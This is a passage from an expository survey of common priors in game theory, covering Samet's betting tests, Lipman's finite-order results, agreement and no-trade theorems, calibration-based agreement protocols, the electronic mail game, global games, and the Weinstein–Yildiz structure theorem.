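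A bet on the state alone would not have done this. Ann's belief is 0.8 or 0.2, depending on her signal, and Bob's belief of 1/3 lies between them. If a bet on the state attracts both types of Ann, a Bob with a bad signal would also want Ann's side of it, so he would refuse to take the other. An analyst who looked only for public disagreement over the state would therefore miss the inconsistency.

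One direction of the theorem has a one-line proof. Under a common prior, averaging an agent's expected gain over that agent's types gives the agent's average gain under the prior. These averages sum to zero across the agents, so they can't all be positive. For the other direction, Samet uses each agent's set of possible priors. These sets are convex, so if Ann's and Bob's have no point in common, some plane separates them. The plane's coefficients are the payments of an agreeable bet.

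### A prior that generates beliefs and one that merely fits them

Bayes' rule does not constrain what an agent believes after receiving information to which the common prior gives zero probability. Such a prior can therefore be consistent with everyone's beliefs without generating them. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, draws this distinction and requires the prior to generate the beliefs. Under his definition, every piece of information has positive prior probability, so every belief follows from the prior by updating.

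Bach and Perea's example with three worlds shows the difference. In the second world, Alice assigns probability 2/7 to the first world and 5/7 to the second, while Bob is certain of the third. A prior that puts all its weight on the third world contradicts neither agent's beliefs, but it doesn't generate Alice's because it gives zero probability to the information she received. No other prior generates her beliefs either, because Bob's certainty means the second world must have zero weight, and Alice's 2:5 ratio means the first must then have zero weight too.

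Because a compatible prior exists, Alice and Bob have no agreeable bet. Hellman and Pintér (2025), in *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, call a bet acceptable if nobody ever expects to lose and somebody sometimes expects to gain. Alice and Bob do have an acceptable bet, in which Bob pays Alice 1 in the second world and nothing otherwise. Bob never expects to lose anything, and Alice expects to gain 5/7 whenever she thinks the second world possible. Morris proved that a finite model has a common prior giving every type positive probability if and only if it has no acceptable bet.

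The distinction makes no difference for Ann and Bob, because each of their types gives positive probability to every world it cannot rule out, and all the worlds are connected. It matters in the enlarged list with the doubting Bobs. The original prior gives the added types no probability, so it is compatible with the whole list but explains nothing about those types' beliefs. A model can also split into separate parts, with everyone certain of the part they are in. A common prior for any one part is then compatible with the whole model. The useful test is therefore whether a prior generates the beliefs in the smallest belief-closed set that contains the actual situation.

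### How rare common priors are

Suppose a modeller fixes what each agent can tell apart and then picks the probabilities at random. Ann and Bob have four types between them, and each type spreads its probability over four of the eight worlds. That takes three free numbers per type, or twelve in all, whereas a common prior over the eight worlds has only seven. Beliefs that come from a common prior therefore form a seven-dimensional surface in a twelve-dimensional space, and a random choice almost never lands on it. Yaw Nyarko proved in 2010 that in a finite Harsanyi type space, the beliefs consistent with a common prior have measure zero.

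Hellman and Samet reached a similar result without measuring volume, and found an exception. Where the worlds connect without any cycles, every choice of beliefs passes the ratio test and is compatible with a common prior. Where there are cycles, the consistent beliefs are nowhere dense, so there are inconsistent beliefs arbitrarily close to any consistent ones. The modeller can check for cycles by counting information sets. With *n* agents and *W* connected worlds, the agents have at most (*n* − 1)*W* + 1 information sets in total, and there are no cycles exactly when they have that many. Alice and Bob have four, the maximum for three worlds, so their worlds have no cycles. Ann and Bob also have four, but the maximum for eight worlds is nine, so their worlds do have cycles. If the worlds are all the combinations of the agents' types, as in Harsanyi's models, there are cycles whenever at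 least two agents have at least two types each.

These results show that a list with hand-picked beliefs will almost certainly fail the tests unless the modeller built it from a prior. But they depend on picking the probabilities independently. Two forecasters who trained on the same weather records did not pick theirs independently, and their beliefs may well be consistent with a common prior. The results also depend on what counts as a small change, since Lipman shows that common priors can match almost any beliefs up to any chosen finite order.

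### Agreement and the absence of trade

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two people have a common prior, and it is common knowledge that one gives an event probability *α* and the other gives it *β*, then *α* = *β*. Samet sets out a quick proof using iterated expectations. If Ann's probability *α* is common knowledge, Bob's expectation of it is *α*, Ann's expectation of his expectation is *α*, and so on, so every term in the series is *α*. Likewise, every term in the series that starts with Bob's probability is *β*. With a common prior the two series have the same limit, so *α* = *β*.

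Two people with a common prior can assign different probabilities to an event even when each knows the other's probability. In an example of Aumann's, there are four equally likely worlds. Ann learns whether the world is one of the first two or one of the last two, and Bob learns only whether it is the fourth. The event is "the world is the first or the fourth", and the world is in fact the first. Ann's probability is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each knows the other's. But Bob doesn't know that Ann knows his probability, because for all he knows the world is the third, in which case she would think it might be the fourth and he might be certain of the event.

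If they tell each other their probabilities, the difference disappears. Bob announces 1/3, which rules out the fourth world. Ann then announces that she is still at 1/2. She would have moved to 0 in the third world, so Bob rules that world out and moves to 1/2 as well. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such exchanges always end in agreement when there are finitely many worlds. In 2005 Scott Aaronson showed that two Bayesians with a common prior need at most on the order of 1/(*ε*²*δ*) messages to get within *ε* of each other with probability 1 − *δ*, however complicated the prior.

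The no-trade theorem applies the same reasoning to markets. Lipman considers an asset worth 1 or 2. Its owner gives probability 2/3 to the low value, a potential buyer gives it 1/3, and neither has any private information. The owner expects it to be worth 4/3 and the buyer expects 5/3, so it is common knowledge that both gain from a sale at 3/2. If risk-neutral agents have a common prior, strict gains from trade can never be common knowledge, however different their private information. Assuming a common prior therefore rules out purely speculative trade. To explain why people trade, a modeller needs to include some other motive or people who make mistakes.

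### Whether to assume a common prior

The usual argument for assuming a common prior, which goes back to Harsanyi, is that people without any information have no grounds for assigning different probabilities, so their beliefs should differ only because they have learned different things. Hanson (2006) reports a stronger argument by Aumann, that common knowledge of rationality implies a common prior, since rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs.

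Morris and Faruk Gul were not persuaded that rational agents must share a prior. Bayes' rule tells an agent how to revise a probability but not where to start, so two agents can follow it and still differ. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists accept personal utilities but not personal probabilities, when the standard theory derives both separately for each person. A defender of common priors can answer that evidence bears on probabilities in a way that it does not bear on tastes. Hanson strengthens this answer somewhat by asking what agents believe about where their priors came from. An agent who keeps a prior that differs from other people's has to think that its own prior would have been different only if the relevant chances had been different, and that the variation in other people's priors is unrelated to those chances. Hanson concludes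 that Bayesians who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. Agents can also disagree about those origins, however, so the dispute remains open.

Morris also argues against a common prior by pointing out that people often disagree in public. Few of these disagreements conflict with a common prior, because the agreement theorem rules out disagreement only when it is common knowledge among people who all update correctly and all know that everyone does. Open speculative bets come closer to meeting those conditions, so they are better evidence for Morris.

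Gul's exchange with Aumann in 1998 was partly about the earlier stage at which the agents supposedly held their common prior, since in many models no such stage ever happened. Lipman likewise describes the worlds other than the actual one as fictitious constructs that help describe the agents' beliefs. The four tests answer this objection well, because they give the assumption a meaning in terms of present beliefs and bets. But Hellman and Pintér show that this answer is limited in infinite models, where the absence of acceptable bets is still a meaningful condition on beliefs, but in general no single distribution, or set of distributions, represents it. They prefer to speak of consistent beliefs rather than a common prior.

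There is also a practical argument for assuming a common prior, which is that a model with differing priors can produce almost any outcome. Hellman answers it by measuring how far apart the agents are. For two agents, the prior distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the closest pair of priors, one for each agent, that would account for their present beliefs. If the distance is *δ*, their commonly known probabilities for an event cannot differ by more than *δ*, and no bet with stakes of at most 1 can give both of them a commonly known expected gain above *δ*. For Ann and Bob the distance is 1/15. The closest priors give Ann's good signal a probability of 2/3 and Bob's a probability of 3/5. A bet with stakes of up to 100 can therefore give both of them a commonly known expected gain of at most about 6.67 each, even though they started with probabilities of 1/2 and 2/3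 for the good state.

Assuming a common prior is reasonable when the agents learned from the same sources and the model is meant to study the effects of their private information. It is a poor choice for studying somebody's mistake. If a common prior gives the actual situation positive probability, no agent in that situation can be certain of something false, so the model excludes the thief who is wrongly certain about the householder.

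### Reaching agreement without a common prior

Recent work in computer science keeps the agreement theorem's conclusion but replaces the common prior with a condition on how well each party's predictions match the outcomes. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) considers a doctor and a machine-learning model that have different information about each patient. For each case, they take turns announcing a prediction between 0 and 1 until they are within *ε* of each other, and then both receive the outcome. Neither needs a prior, but each must satisfy a condition that the paper calls conversation calibration. For example, for the model to satisfy it, the outcomes must average 0.7 over all the cases in which the doctor announced 0.4 and the model then predicted 0.7 in a given round.

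If both parties are calibrated in this way over enough cases, they agree within 1/(*ε*²*δ*) rounds on all but a fraction *δ* of them. The proof tracks the average squared error of the predictions. Suppose the doctor predicts 0.4, the model predicts 0.7, and outcomes in such cases do average 0.7. Then the model's average squared error is lower than the doctor's by (0.7 − 0.4)². Every round that ends in disagreement therefore cuts the error by at least *ε*². The average error can't start above 1, so if a fraction *δ* of conversations are still going after *K* rounds, *Kδε*² is at most 1. The same argument shows that long conversations make the final prediction more accurate.

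This matches Aaronson's bound under a weaker assumption, because Bayesians who update on a correct prior are automatically calibrated in this sense. The guarantee is still loose, allowing 1,000 rounds when *ε* and *δ* are both 0.1. The bound falls to 1/(*εδ*), or 100 rounds, if the parties announce only the action they would take, such as which test to order, and stop when each thinks the other's choice is nearly as good as its own. This smaller bound does not grow with the number of possible outcomes. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) builds on these protocols to combine what the two parties know.

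A long track record with visible outcomes replaces the prior. The calibration condition does not constrain any single decision, so to get a guarantee for one conversation, Collina and colleagues again assume Bayesians with a shared prior. The calibration condition also leaves the parties' higher-order beliefs unspecified, so it cannot replace a common prior in a model where those beliefs drive behaviour.

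*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) keeps Bayesian agents but lets them start with different priors. The agents, some human and some artificial, have to come within *ε* of each other on several objectives. They first exchange messages that refine everyone's information until no cycles remain. By Hellman and Samet's theorem, their beliefs must then have a common prior, whatever priors they started with. From there the agents follow Aaronson's procedure. The 2026 version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, adds that with enough agents or objectives, no amount of computing power or rationality can avoid the communication overhead.

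Removing the cycles can take a lot of communication. Ann and Bob have four information sets in total and need nine, so they may need five separate refinements, after which the average set contains fewer than two of the eight worlds. Two agents with ten types each and 1,000 worlds may need 981 refinements. By then each agent has learned almost everything the model leaves open, so they have little left to disagree about.

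## What a common prior restricts at finite orders

The four tests for a common prior all use a complete type space, which specifies beliefs of every order, but questioning real agents may reveal only two or three orders. Lipman showed that, in a finite model, the only thing a common prior implies for beliefs up to a fixed order is that the agents' priors share a support, meaning that they give positive probability to the same worlds.

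Ann and Bob failed all four tests when their priors were 1/2 and 2/3. But their priors have the same support, so for any order *N*, another model with a common prior contains a world where two people hold exactly the beliefs that Ann and Bob hold at orders 1 to *N*.

### A shared support

Let *p*ᵢ(*s*) be the probability that agent *i* gives to world *s* when *s* is the actual world. Call a world reachable if a route of the kind used in the ratio test leads to it from the actual world. The agents share a support if, for every reachable world *s* and every pair of agents *i* and *j*,

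*p*ᵢ(*s*) = 0 if and only if *p*ⱼ(*s*) = 0.

Lipman also states the condition in terms of beliefs about beliefs, as common knowledge that no agent gives positive probability to the combination of an event happening and another agent giving that event probability zero. For example, an agent violates the condition by thinking "the value is low, and the other agent is certain that it is not". A common prior would have given that combination positive probability, and the other agent could not have lowered the probability of a low value to zero without evidence against it. Two orders of belief are enough to rule out a common prior here. The householder who realises that the thief is certain her probability is 0.8 also violates the condition, because she knows that it is 0.2.

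A prior that merely had to fit everyone's beliefs, without generating them, would have almost no implications at finite orders.

### Copying the worlds

Lipman illustrates the theorem with the asset worth 1 or 2. The owner gives the low value probability 2/3, and the buyer gives it 1/3. The original model has two worlds, low and high. To match its beliefs up to order *N* with a common prior, Lipman makes 2ᴺ copies of each world and treats all copies as equally likely.

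The owner now needs information that makes the low value twice as likely as the high one. Each of her information sets, or cells, therefore contains two low copies and one high copy, until the low copies run out. The leftover high copies form a last cell. The buyer's cells are the mirror image. With *N* = 2 there are four low worlds, L1 to L4, and four high worlds, H1 to H4:

| Cell | Worlds in the cell | Probability of the low value |
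|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 | L1, L2, H1 | 2/3 |
| Owner 2 | L3, L4, H2 | 2/3 |
| Owner 3 | H3, H4 | 0 |
| Buyer 1 | L1, H1, H2 | 1/3 |
| Buyer 2 | L2, H3, H4 | 1/3 |
| Buyer 3 | L3, L4 | 1 |

Suppose the actual world is L1 or H1, so that each person is in their first cell.

- **Order 1.** The owner gives the low value 2/3 and the buyer gives it 1/3, as in the original.
- **Order 2.** The owner thinks L1, L2 and H1 possible. The buyer is in cell 1 at L1 and H1 and in cell 2 at L2, and his probability is 1/3 in both cells. So she gives 2/3 to "low, and the buyer's probability is 1/3" and 1/3 to "high, and the buyer's probability is 1/3", as in the original. The buyer thinks L1, H1 and H2 possible, and the owner's probability is 2/3 in all of them.
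- **Order 3.** At L2, the buyer would be in cell 2 and would think L2, H3 and H4 possible. At H3 and H4 the owner is certain that the value is high. A buyer in cell 2 therefore gives probability 2/3 to the owner being certain of the high value. The owner gives L2 probability 1/3, so she is no longer certain that the buyer knows her probability is 2/3. In the original model she is certain of it. The buyer's third-order belief goes wrong in the same way at H2.

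The agents disagree in the original because they have different priors, but in the copy because they have different information. Each further doubling of the copies raises by one the lowest order at which beliefs in the copy differ from those in the original. The doubling cannot continue forever, because no prior makes infinitely many worlds equally likely.

For the general theorem, Lipman lets the copies have unequal weights. Suppose the owner's first cell contains only the first copies, with weights 2 for low and 1 for high. The buyer's first cell contains the first and second copies, and their combined weights must be in the ratio 1 to 2. Weights of 1 for low and 5 for high on the second copies bring the totals to 3 and 6. The owner's next cell contains the second and third copies, and weights of 15 and 3 on the third copies restore her ratio of 2 to 1. The weights must grow quickly enough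 for every new copy to have a positive weight. The method would fail if the buyer gave the low value probability zero, because his first cell already contains a low copy with weight 2 and no second copy can cancel it.

### Mutual knowledge of gains from trade

In the original model, it is common knowledge that each person expects to gain 1/6 from a sale at 3/2. By the no-trade theorem, this cannot happen under a common prior.

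In the copied model with *N* = 2, both people at L1 still expect to gain, and each knows that the other does. But the owner does not know that the buyer knows she expects to gain, because the buyer would not know it at L2. In general, matching *N* orders of belief makes the gains mutual knowledge of order *N* − 1. (Lipman gives the order as *N*, which fits if the expectations themselves count as the first order.) So a common prior allows mutual knowledge of gains from trade to any finite order, but not common knowledge of them.

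The no-trade theorem was already well known to fail without a common prior, and also when mutual knowledge of high order replaces common knowledge. Lipman's construction shows that these are the same result.

Gains and losses have to average out to zero in the copied model, and the losses occur in the last cells. An owner who knows that the asset is worth 2 would lose 1/2 by selling at 3/2, and she is in that position with probability 1/4. In the other cells, which have total probability 3/4, she expects to gain 1/6. These contribute a loss of 1/8 and a gain of 1/8 to her overall expectation, so they cancel. The last cell has probability 1/4 however large *N* is, although nobody in the original model has inside information. These calculations assume that the sale goes through whatever each person knows. An owner who can sell only to a willing buyer also has to consider what his willingness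 reveals.

### How rare the matching worlds are

A common prior can match many orders of belief only if it assigns the match a low probability. This follows from an inequality in Lipman's (2010) proof in *Finite order implications of common priors in infinite models*.

For any common prior, let *q*ₖ be the prior probability that the owner's beliefs match the original model at orders 1 to *k*, and let *r*ₖ be the same for the buyer. An owner whose beliefs match through order *k* + 1 is certain that the buyer's match through order *k*. Apart from worlds of probability zero, then, the worlds counted in *q*ₖ₊₁ are all among those counted in *r*ₖ. The value is low in 2/3 of the first group, by probability, and in 1/3 of the second. Hence

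(2/3)*q*ₖ₊₁ ≤ (1/3)*r*ₖ, so *q*ₖ₊₁ ≤ *r*ₖ/2.

The same argument with the high value gives *r*ₖ₊₁ ≤ *q*ₖ/2. The bound halves with every order, so *q*ₖ is at most 1/2ᵏ⁻¹. In the model with eight worlds, *q*₁ is 3/4 and *q*₂ is 3/8. Matching ten orders requires a situation with a prior probability of at most 1/512. This low probability matters if the modeller takes the prior to describe how often such situations arise, but not if the prior only describes present beliefs.

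With infinitely many worlds, the same inequality can rule out a common prior even when the supports agree. Suppose two people without private information guess a positive whole number. One gives the number *n* probability 1/2ⁿ, the other gives it 2/3ⁿ, and these beliefs are common knowledge. Let *q* be the probability, under some common prior, that the first person's beliefs match at orders 1 and 2. Then *q*/2ⁿ is at most 2/3ⁿ for every *n*, so *q* is at most 2(2/3)ⁿ. This bound tends to zero as *n* grows, so *q* is zero and no common prior can generate even these two orders of belief.

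Lipman's result for countable models, whose worlds can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, therefore adds a condition on the tails of the priors. It must be possible to choose a prior for each agent, consistent with that agent's beliefs, and a single finite number *L*, so that the ratio of any two agents' prior probabilities lies between 1/*L* and *L* in every world. In a finite model with a shared support, the ratios take only finitely many values, so some *L* always works. In the number example the ratio is (3/2)ⁿ/2, which has no upper limit.

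A shared support and this tail condition suffice in every countable model. Lipman proves that both are necessary when each world has its own state of nature and any two agents' information links all the worlds within some fixed number of steps. The tail condition can be dropped if only finitely many worlds lie within any given number of steps of the actual one. This holds in the messenger model because its types consider only neighbouring types possible.

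### Whether almost all worlds have a common prior

A corollary of Lipman's theorem is that, for every world in the universal type space and any finite order, some finite world with a common prior has arbitrarily close beliefs up to that order. This sounds like a defence of common priors, but the two worlds may differ widely at higher orders.

In the supplemental notes, Lipman proves the corollary in three steps. First, he uses Mertens and Zamir's theorem that finite models can approximate any world. Second, if the agents in a finite model do not share a support, he moves a small fraction of each agent's probability evenly onto all the worlds that agent cannot rule out. Third, his own theorem gives a common prior that matches the adjusted beliefs up to any chosen order. By this measure, even the thief who is wrongly certain about the householder has beliefs close to those of some agent in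 a common-prior model.

Lipman warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because behaviour can change abruptly between worlds that are close in this sense. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2006), in *Topologies on types*, measure closeness by behaviour instead and find worlds that are not close to any finite common-prior model. Their example is a trade that two players can accept or refuse. If both accept, player 1 gains 1 and player 2 loses 2 in one state, while player 1 loses 2 and player 2 gains 1 in the other. A player who accepts alone loses 2, and refusing gives 0. Both players can accept if it is common belief that each is certain the state favours them.

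Under a common prior, accepting cannot even come within 1/4 of being a best response. To come that close, a player must assign probability at least 7/12 to the other accepting and the state being favourable. Averaged over the prior, this would require the state to favour each player in at least 7/12 of the cases where both accept, which is impossible because the state cannot favour both at once.

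Chen, Di Tillio and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing the Strategic Impact of Misspecified Beliefs*, reverse the corollary. When closeness is measured by behaviour, types with a common prior are nowhere dense, so every type has others arbitrarily close to it that no common-prior type approximates. They reach the same conclusion for whole type spaces, even with Lipman's order-by-order measure of closeness. The copied model shows why comparing whole spaces matters. Its first cells resemble the original owner and buyer, but the owner who knows that the asset is worth 2 resembles nobody in the original.

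A modeller who already accepts a common prior loses little by also assuming finitely many types. Gossner and Veiel (2026) prove in *Direct Representations for Interim Correlated Rationalizability* that for any fixed finite game, finite common-prior models can approximate the joint distribution of states and rationalizable actions in any common-prior model.

### Common priors of a chosen order

*An Explicit Approach to Modeling Finite-Order Type Spaces and Applications* (Qin and Yang, 2009) constructs common priors that specify beliefs only up to a chosen order. An order-2 prior randomly draws a payoff type for each player, such as what a good is worth to that player, and a first-order belief about the other players' payoff types. The prior is consistent if a player who updates it on their own payoff type and first-order belief arrives at exactly that belief. An order-*k* prior draws payoff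 types and every player's beliefs up to order *k* − 1, with the same consistency requirement.

Order-2 priors already go beyond the usual auction models, in which a bidder's valuation determines the bidder's beliefs about the others. In *Finite-order type spaces and applications*, Qin and Yang (2013) give the example of a bidder for a patent who suspects that a rival has hired a hacker to discover the bidder's valuation. Because the rival may or may not have done this, the model must allow a rival with a given valuation to hold either of two beliefs. Qin and Yang also find that several models known for surprising effects of higher-order uncertainty use only order-2 priors.

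In Qin and Yang's terms, a type space with a common prior is of order *k* if the earlier check, which splits types by their beliefs, produces no new groups after order *k* − 1. Ann and Bob's original four types form a space of order 2. The model with eight worlds is of order 3 because distinguishing the owner's first cell from her second requires her second-order belief.

Qin and Yang also show that two players' differing priors over payoff types can be embedded in a consistent order-2 prior if the priors have the same support. Suppose that, given their own valuations, bidder 1 thinks bidder 2's valuation is high with probability 0.7, and bidder 2 thinks bidder 1's is high with probability 0.4. A prior that draws the two valuations independently with these probabilities gives both bidders the intended beliefs, because neither valuation carries information about the other. Repeating this for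 every pair of valuations and choosing among the resulting priors at random gives a single common prior. It remains consistent because each bidder also learns which belief applies.

This raises the order by only one, whereas Lipman's copies can raise it by more. But it preserves only what the bidders believe about each other's valuations, and may change what they believe about each other's beliefs. It also requires each player to know their own payoff type, so it doesn't cover the asset that both people are trying to value. With three or more players, Qin and Yang's sufficient condition requires any two of them to hold the same belief about a third.

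### What a modeller can test

A modeller with evidence about one situation in a finite model can use beliefs at finitely many orders to refute a shared support, and therefore a common prior. If the support is shared, beliefs at finitely many orders cannot refute a common prior. Refuting a shared support is hard in practice because it requires telling zero from a very small probability, and a person who answers "no chance" may mean one in a thousand.

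A common prior is therefore mostly an assumption about orders that nobody has measured. Lipman points out that if a result about a single situation needs a common prior, and not just the conditions on supports and tails, it must depend on infinitely many orders of belief. So a prediction that uses only the measured orders cannot depend on whether the prior is common.

Evidence from many situations can reveal more, even if it covers only first-order beliefs. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020), in *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, ask which joint distributions of beliefs about a yes-or-no question can come from a common prior. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.8 on half of all days, and another gives it 0.5 on half of all days. On 90% of the days when the first says 0.8, the second says 0.5. If both are updating a common prior that matches these frequencies, it rains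 on 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of all days with the first forecaster at 0.8, and on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of all days with the second at 0.5. So on at least 15% of all days, it must rain while the first says 0.8 and the second does not say 0.5. But the forecasts combine this way on only 5% of all days, so no common prior can produce this pattern.

For two agents, Arieli and colleagues show that a distribution is compatible with a given common prior exactly when it passes every comparison of this kind. For more agents, it is compatible exactly when no mediator could make an expected profit by trading with them at prices where none of them expects to lose. They also find that if yes and no are equally likely beforehand, the covariance between two agents' probabilities cannot fall below −1/32. All these tests assume that the observed frequencies match the prior, so forecasters who share a mistaken prior could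 fail them.

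## Cases where the omitted orders change the prediction

A truncation is a model that specifies beliefs up to some order and fills in the rest by assumption. In some games, two models that agree on the first hundred orders of belief predict opposite actions, so a modeller cannot always fill in the higher orders with whatever is convenient, such as a common prior. The best-known example is the game in Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), which resembles the two generals problem.

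### The electronic mail game

Two generals face an enemy who is strong or weak with probability 1/2 each. Their payoffs restate those in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017). A general who holds back gets 0. If the enemy is weak and both generals attack, each gains 1. A general who attacks alone, or attacks a strong enemy, loses 2. If a general assigns probability *p* to the enemy being weak and the other general attacking, the expected payoff from attacking is *p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 2/3.

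General A learns whether the enemy is weak, but General B does not. If the enemy is weak, the generals' computers automatically exchange messages: A's sends the first, and each computer answers every message it receives. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops at the first loss, which takes 100 messages on average. Each general then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and decides whether to attack.

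A general's type is the number on the screen, so A2 is General A after sending two messages. The likeliest combinations are:

| Types | Enemy | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| A0, B0 | strong | 0.5 |
| A1, B0 | weak | 0.005 |
| A1, B1 | weak | 0.00495 |
| A2, B1 | weak | 0.00490 |
| A2, B2 | weak | 0.00485 |

The argument against attacking starts from A0 and works upwards:

1. A0 knows that the enemy is strong, so A0 holds.
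2. B0 has received nothing. Either the enemy is strong or A's first message got lost, and B0 gives the strong enemy probability 0.5/0.505, or about 0.99. B0 holds.
3. A1 has sent a message and received no reply. Either the message got lost, in which case B is B0, or B's reply did, in which case B is B1. A1 gives B0 probability 0.005/0.00995, which equals 1/(2 − 0.01), or about 0.5025. B0 holds, so even if B1 is sure to attack, A1's chance of success is only 0.4975. Attacking would lose about 0.51 on average, so A1 holds.
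4. B1 gives probability 0.5025 to A being A1, who holds. B1 therefore holds too.

Every later type likewise gives probability 0.5025 to the possibility that its own last message was lost, in which case the other general is the previous type in the argument, who holds. So neither general ever attacks, even after ten thousand messages. Better equipment does not help, because with a loss rate of one in a million the probability is still just above one half.

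If the enemy's weakness were common knowledge, both attacking would be an equilibrium, and so would both holding. After a long exchange of messages, however, holding is the only rationalizable action. Each delivered message adds an order of mutual knowledge, so a modeller who checked only twenty orders of belief could not tell a long exchange from common knowledge.

The result depends on the payoffs. A general who gained 2 from success and lost 1 from failure would need only a 1/3 chance of success, so 0.4975 would be enough.

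The coordination failure also depends on the automatic replies. If B instead attacks on receiving a single message and never replies, A is 99% sure that the message arrived and expects a payoff of 0.97 from attacking. With automatic replies, A's confidence that the message arrived falls from 0.99 to 0.4975 when no reply comes. *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game* (Binmore and Samuelson, 2001) finds several equilibria when players choose whether to send costly messages. In one of them, a player sends a single message and the two coordinate whenever it arrives. However, *Faulty Communication* shows that coordination still fails with more realistic message timing and with more than two players.

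### The same spreading in a global game

In a global game, each player observes the payoffs with a small error. Van Damme and Carlsson introduced the idea in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), and Morris and Shin work through one of van Damme and Carlsson's examples in *Global Games* (2000). In the generals' terms, each general gets *θ* if both attack. A general who attacks alone gets *θ* − 1, and one who holds gets 0. When *θ* is above 1, attacking is dominant, meaning it is best whatever the other general does. When *θ* is below 0, holding is dominant. When *θ* is between 0 and 1 and is common knowledge, both attacking and both holding are equilibria.

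Now suppose each general only has a measurement *x* of *θ*, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation *σ*, and beforehand considers every value of *θ* equally likely. The general expects *θ* to be *x*, and expects the other's measurement to be near *x* as well, with standard deviation √2*σ*. If the other general holds whenever their measurement is below some cutoff *k*, attacking is worth

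*x* − Φ((*k* − *x*)/(√2*σ*)),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The second term is the chance that the other general holds.

Let *σ* be 0.1. A general with a measurement below 0 holds, because *θ* is then negative on average. A general with a measurement slightly above 0 thinks there is almost an even chance that the other's is below 0 and that the other will hold. That is too much risk for so small a gain, so this general holds too. The formula gives 0.148 as the new cutoff. Applying it again gives 0.245, then 0.314 and 0.363, and the cutoffs approach 1/2. In the same way, the range of measurements at which a general attacks extends down from 1 towards 1/2. Both generals therefore attack above 1/2 and hold below it, and Morris and Shin show that this is true however small the errors are.

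When measurement errors are smaller, the prediction depends on higher orders of belief. Ruling out an attack by a general who measures 0.35 takes five rounds of elimination when *σ* is 0.1 and about thirty when *σ* is 0.01. More accurate measurements therefore make the first few orders of belief look more like common knowledge, but they don't restore the equilibrium in which both generals attack.

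A general at the cutoff thinks the other is equally likely to attack or hold, so attacking is worth *θ* − 1/2. The action that does better against an opponent equally likely to choose either action is called risk-dominant. Carlsson and van Damme proved that in games with two players and two actions each, iterated elimination leaves only the risk-dominant action as the noise vanishes. For a large population deciding whether to attack, Morris and Shin's shortcut is to find the best response of a player who thinks the share of others attacking is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A modeller can therefore predict behaviour in such games without writing out higher-order beliefs, provided the assumptions about the noise are right.

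Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended the uniqueness result to games with any number of players and actions, as long as players want to take higher actions when others do. But in these games, the action that survives may depend on the exact distribution of the noise.

### Spreading through a network

Agents in a network may need to coordinate only with their neighbours, who have seen most of the same evidence. In *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning*, Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang (2026) ask whether this shared information is enough for them to coordinate. Each agent receives a signal that is right with probability *p* and also sees the signals of everyone within distance *r*. A risky action succeeds only if the state is good and all the agent's neighbours also take it.

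With a large *r*, everybody becomes almost certain of the state. But if the agents stand in a line, each neighbour still sees one signal that the agent does not. With the generals' payoffs, the risky action needs a 2/3 chance of success. Suppose signals are right 60% of the time. Somebody far down the line may have signals so poor that playing safe is best. The next agent sees all but one of those signals, and thinks there is at least a 40% chance that the missing one is as bad as the rest. The chance of success is then at most 60%, so the next agent plays safe too. The same reasoning applies to each agent in turn, up to one who shares no signals with the first. That agent could have seen any signals and would still play safe, so nobody ever takes the risky action, however large *r* is.

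On a two-dimensional grid, a neighbour sees some signals that the agent does not, and the number of these signals grows with *r*. When *r* is large, the agent can predict fairly accurately what proportion of them will be good. Rospuskova and colleagues prove that, when the state is good, the agents can then coordinate on the risky action with a probability that approaches 1 as *r* grows.

Two neighbours are therefore harder to coordinate when they differ by one unpredictable signal than when they differ by hundreds of signals whose average is predictable. On the line, the negative result requires the necessary chance of success to exceed *p*, so it does not cover the generals' payoffs if signals are right 90% of the time.

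### The structure theorem

In these examples, doubt favours the safe or risk-dominant action. *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) shows that a modeller can choose doubts that favour any rationalizable action.

Two electronic mail games use the payoffs of the global game. In both, *θ* is 0.4 whenever the computers send messages, and half of all messages get lost. A general attacks at 0.4 only if the other attacks with probability at least 0.6. In the first game, *θ* might instead have been −0.4. A general who knows that it is −0.4 holds, and this leads every other type to hold as well. In the second game, *θ* might instead have been 1.2, and a general who knows that it is 1.2 attacks. Every other type gives probability 2/3 to the other general being one step closer to that type, and since 2/3 is above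 0.6, everyone attacks. After enough messages, the generals' beliefs in both games match common knowledge that *θ* is 0.4 up to any chosen order.

The high loss rate matters because with a loss rate of 1%, each type would give only probability 0.5025 to the other being one step closer, which is enough to spread holding but not attacking.

The general theorem assumes richness, meaning that every action of every player is strictly dominant in some possible state of nature. Under this assumption, if an action is rationalizable (in the interim correlated sense) for a type in a finite model, then for any order *k* another finite model contains a type with almost the same beliefs up to order *k*, for which that action is the only rationalizable one. The action remains the only one after any sufficiently small further change in beliefs.

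The proof builds the new type from the top of the hierarchy down:

1. If the chosen action only ties with another as a best response, move a sliver of the type's probability to a state in which the chosen action is dominant. This breaks the tie and is the reason the beliefs match only approximately.
2. Since the action is rationalizable, it is the best response to some belief about the state and the other player's action together. Find such a belief.
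3. Wherever this belief pairs a state with the other player taking action *b*, replace "takes action *b*" with "is a type for which *b* is dominant". The probabilities of the states stay the same, so the first-order belief does not change. But the other player's action now follows from the other player's type, so the original action is the only one left.
4. To preserve two orders of belief, use the types from step 3 as the other player's types, and so on up to *k*.

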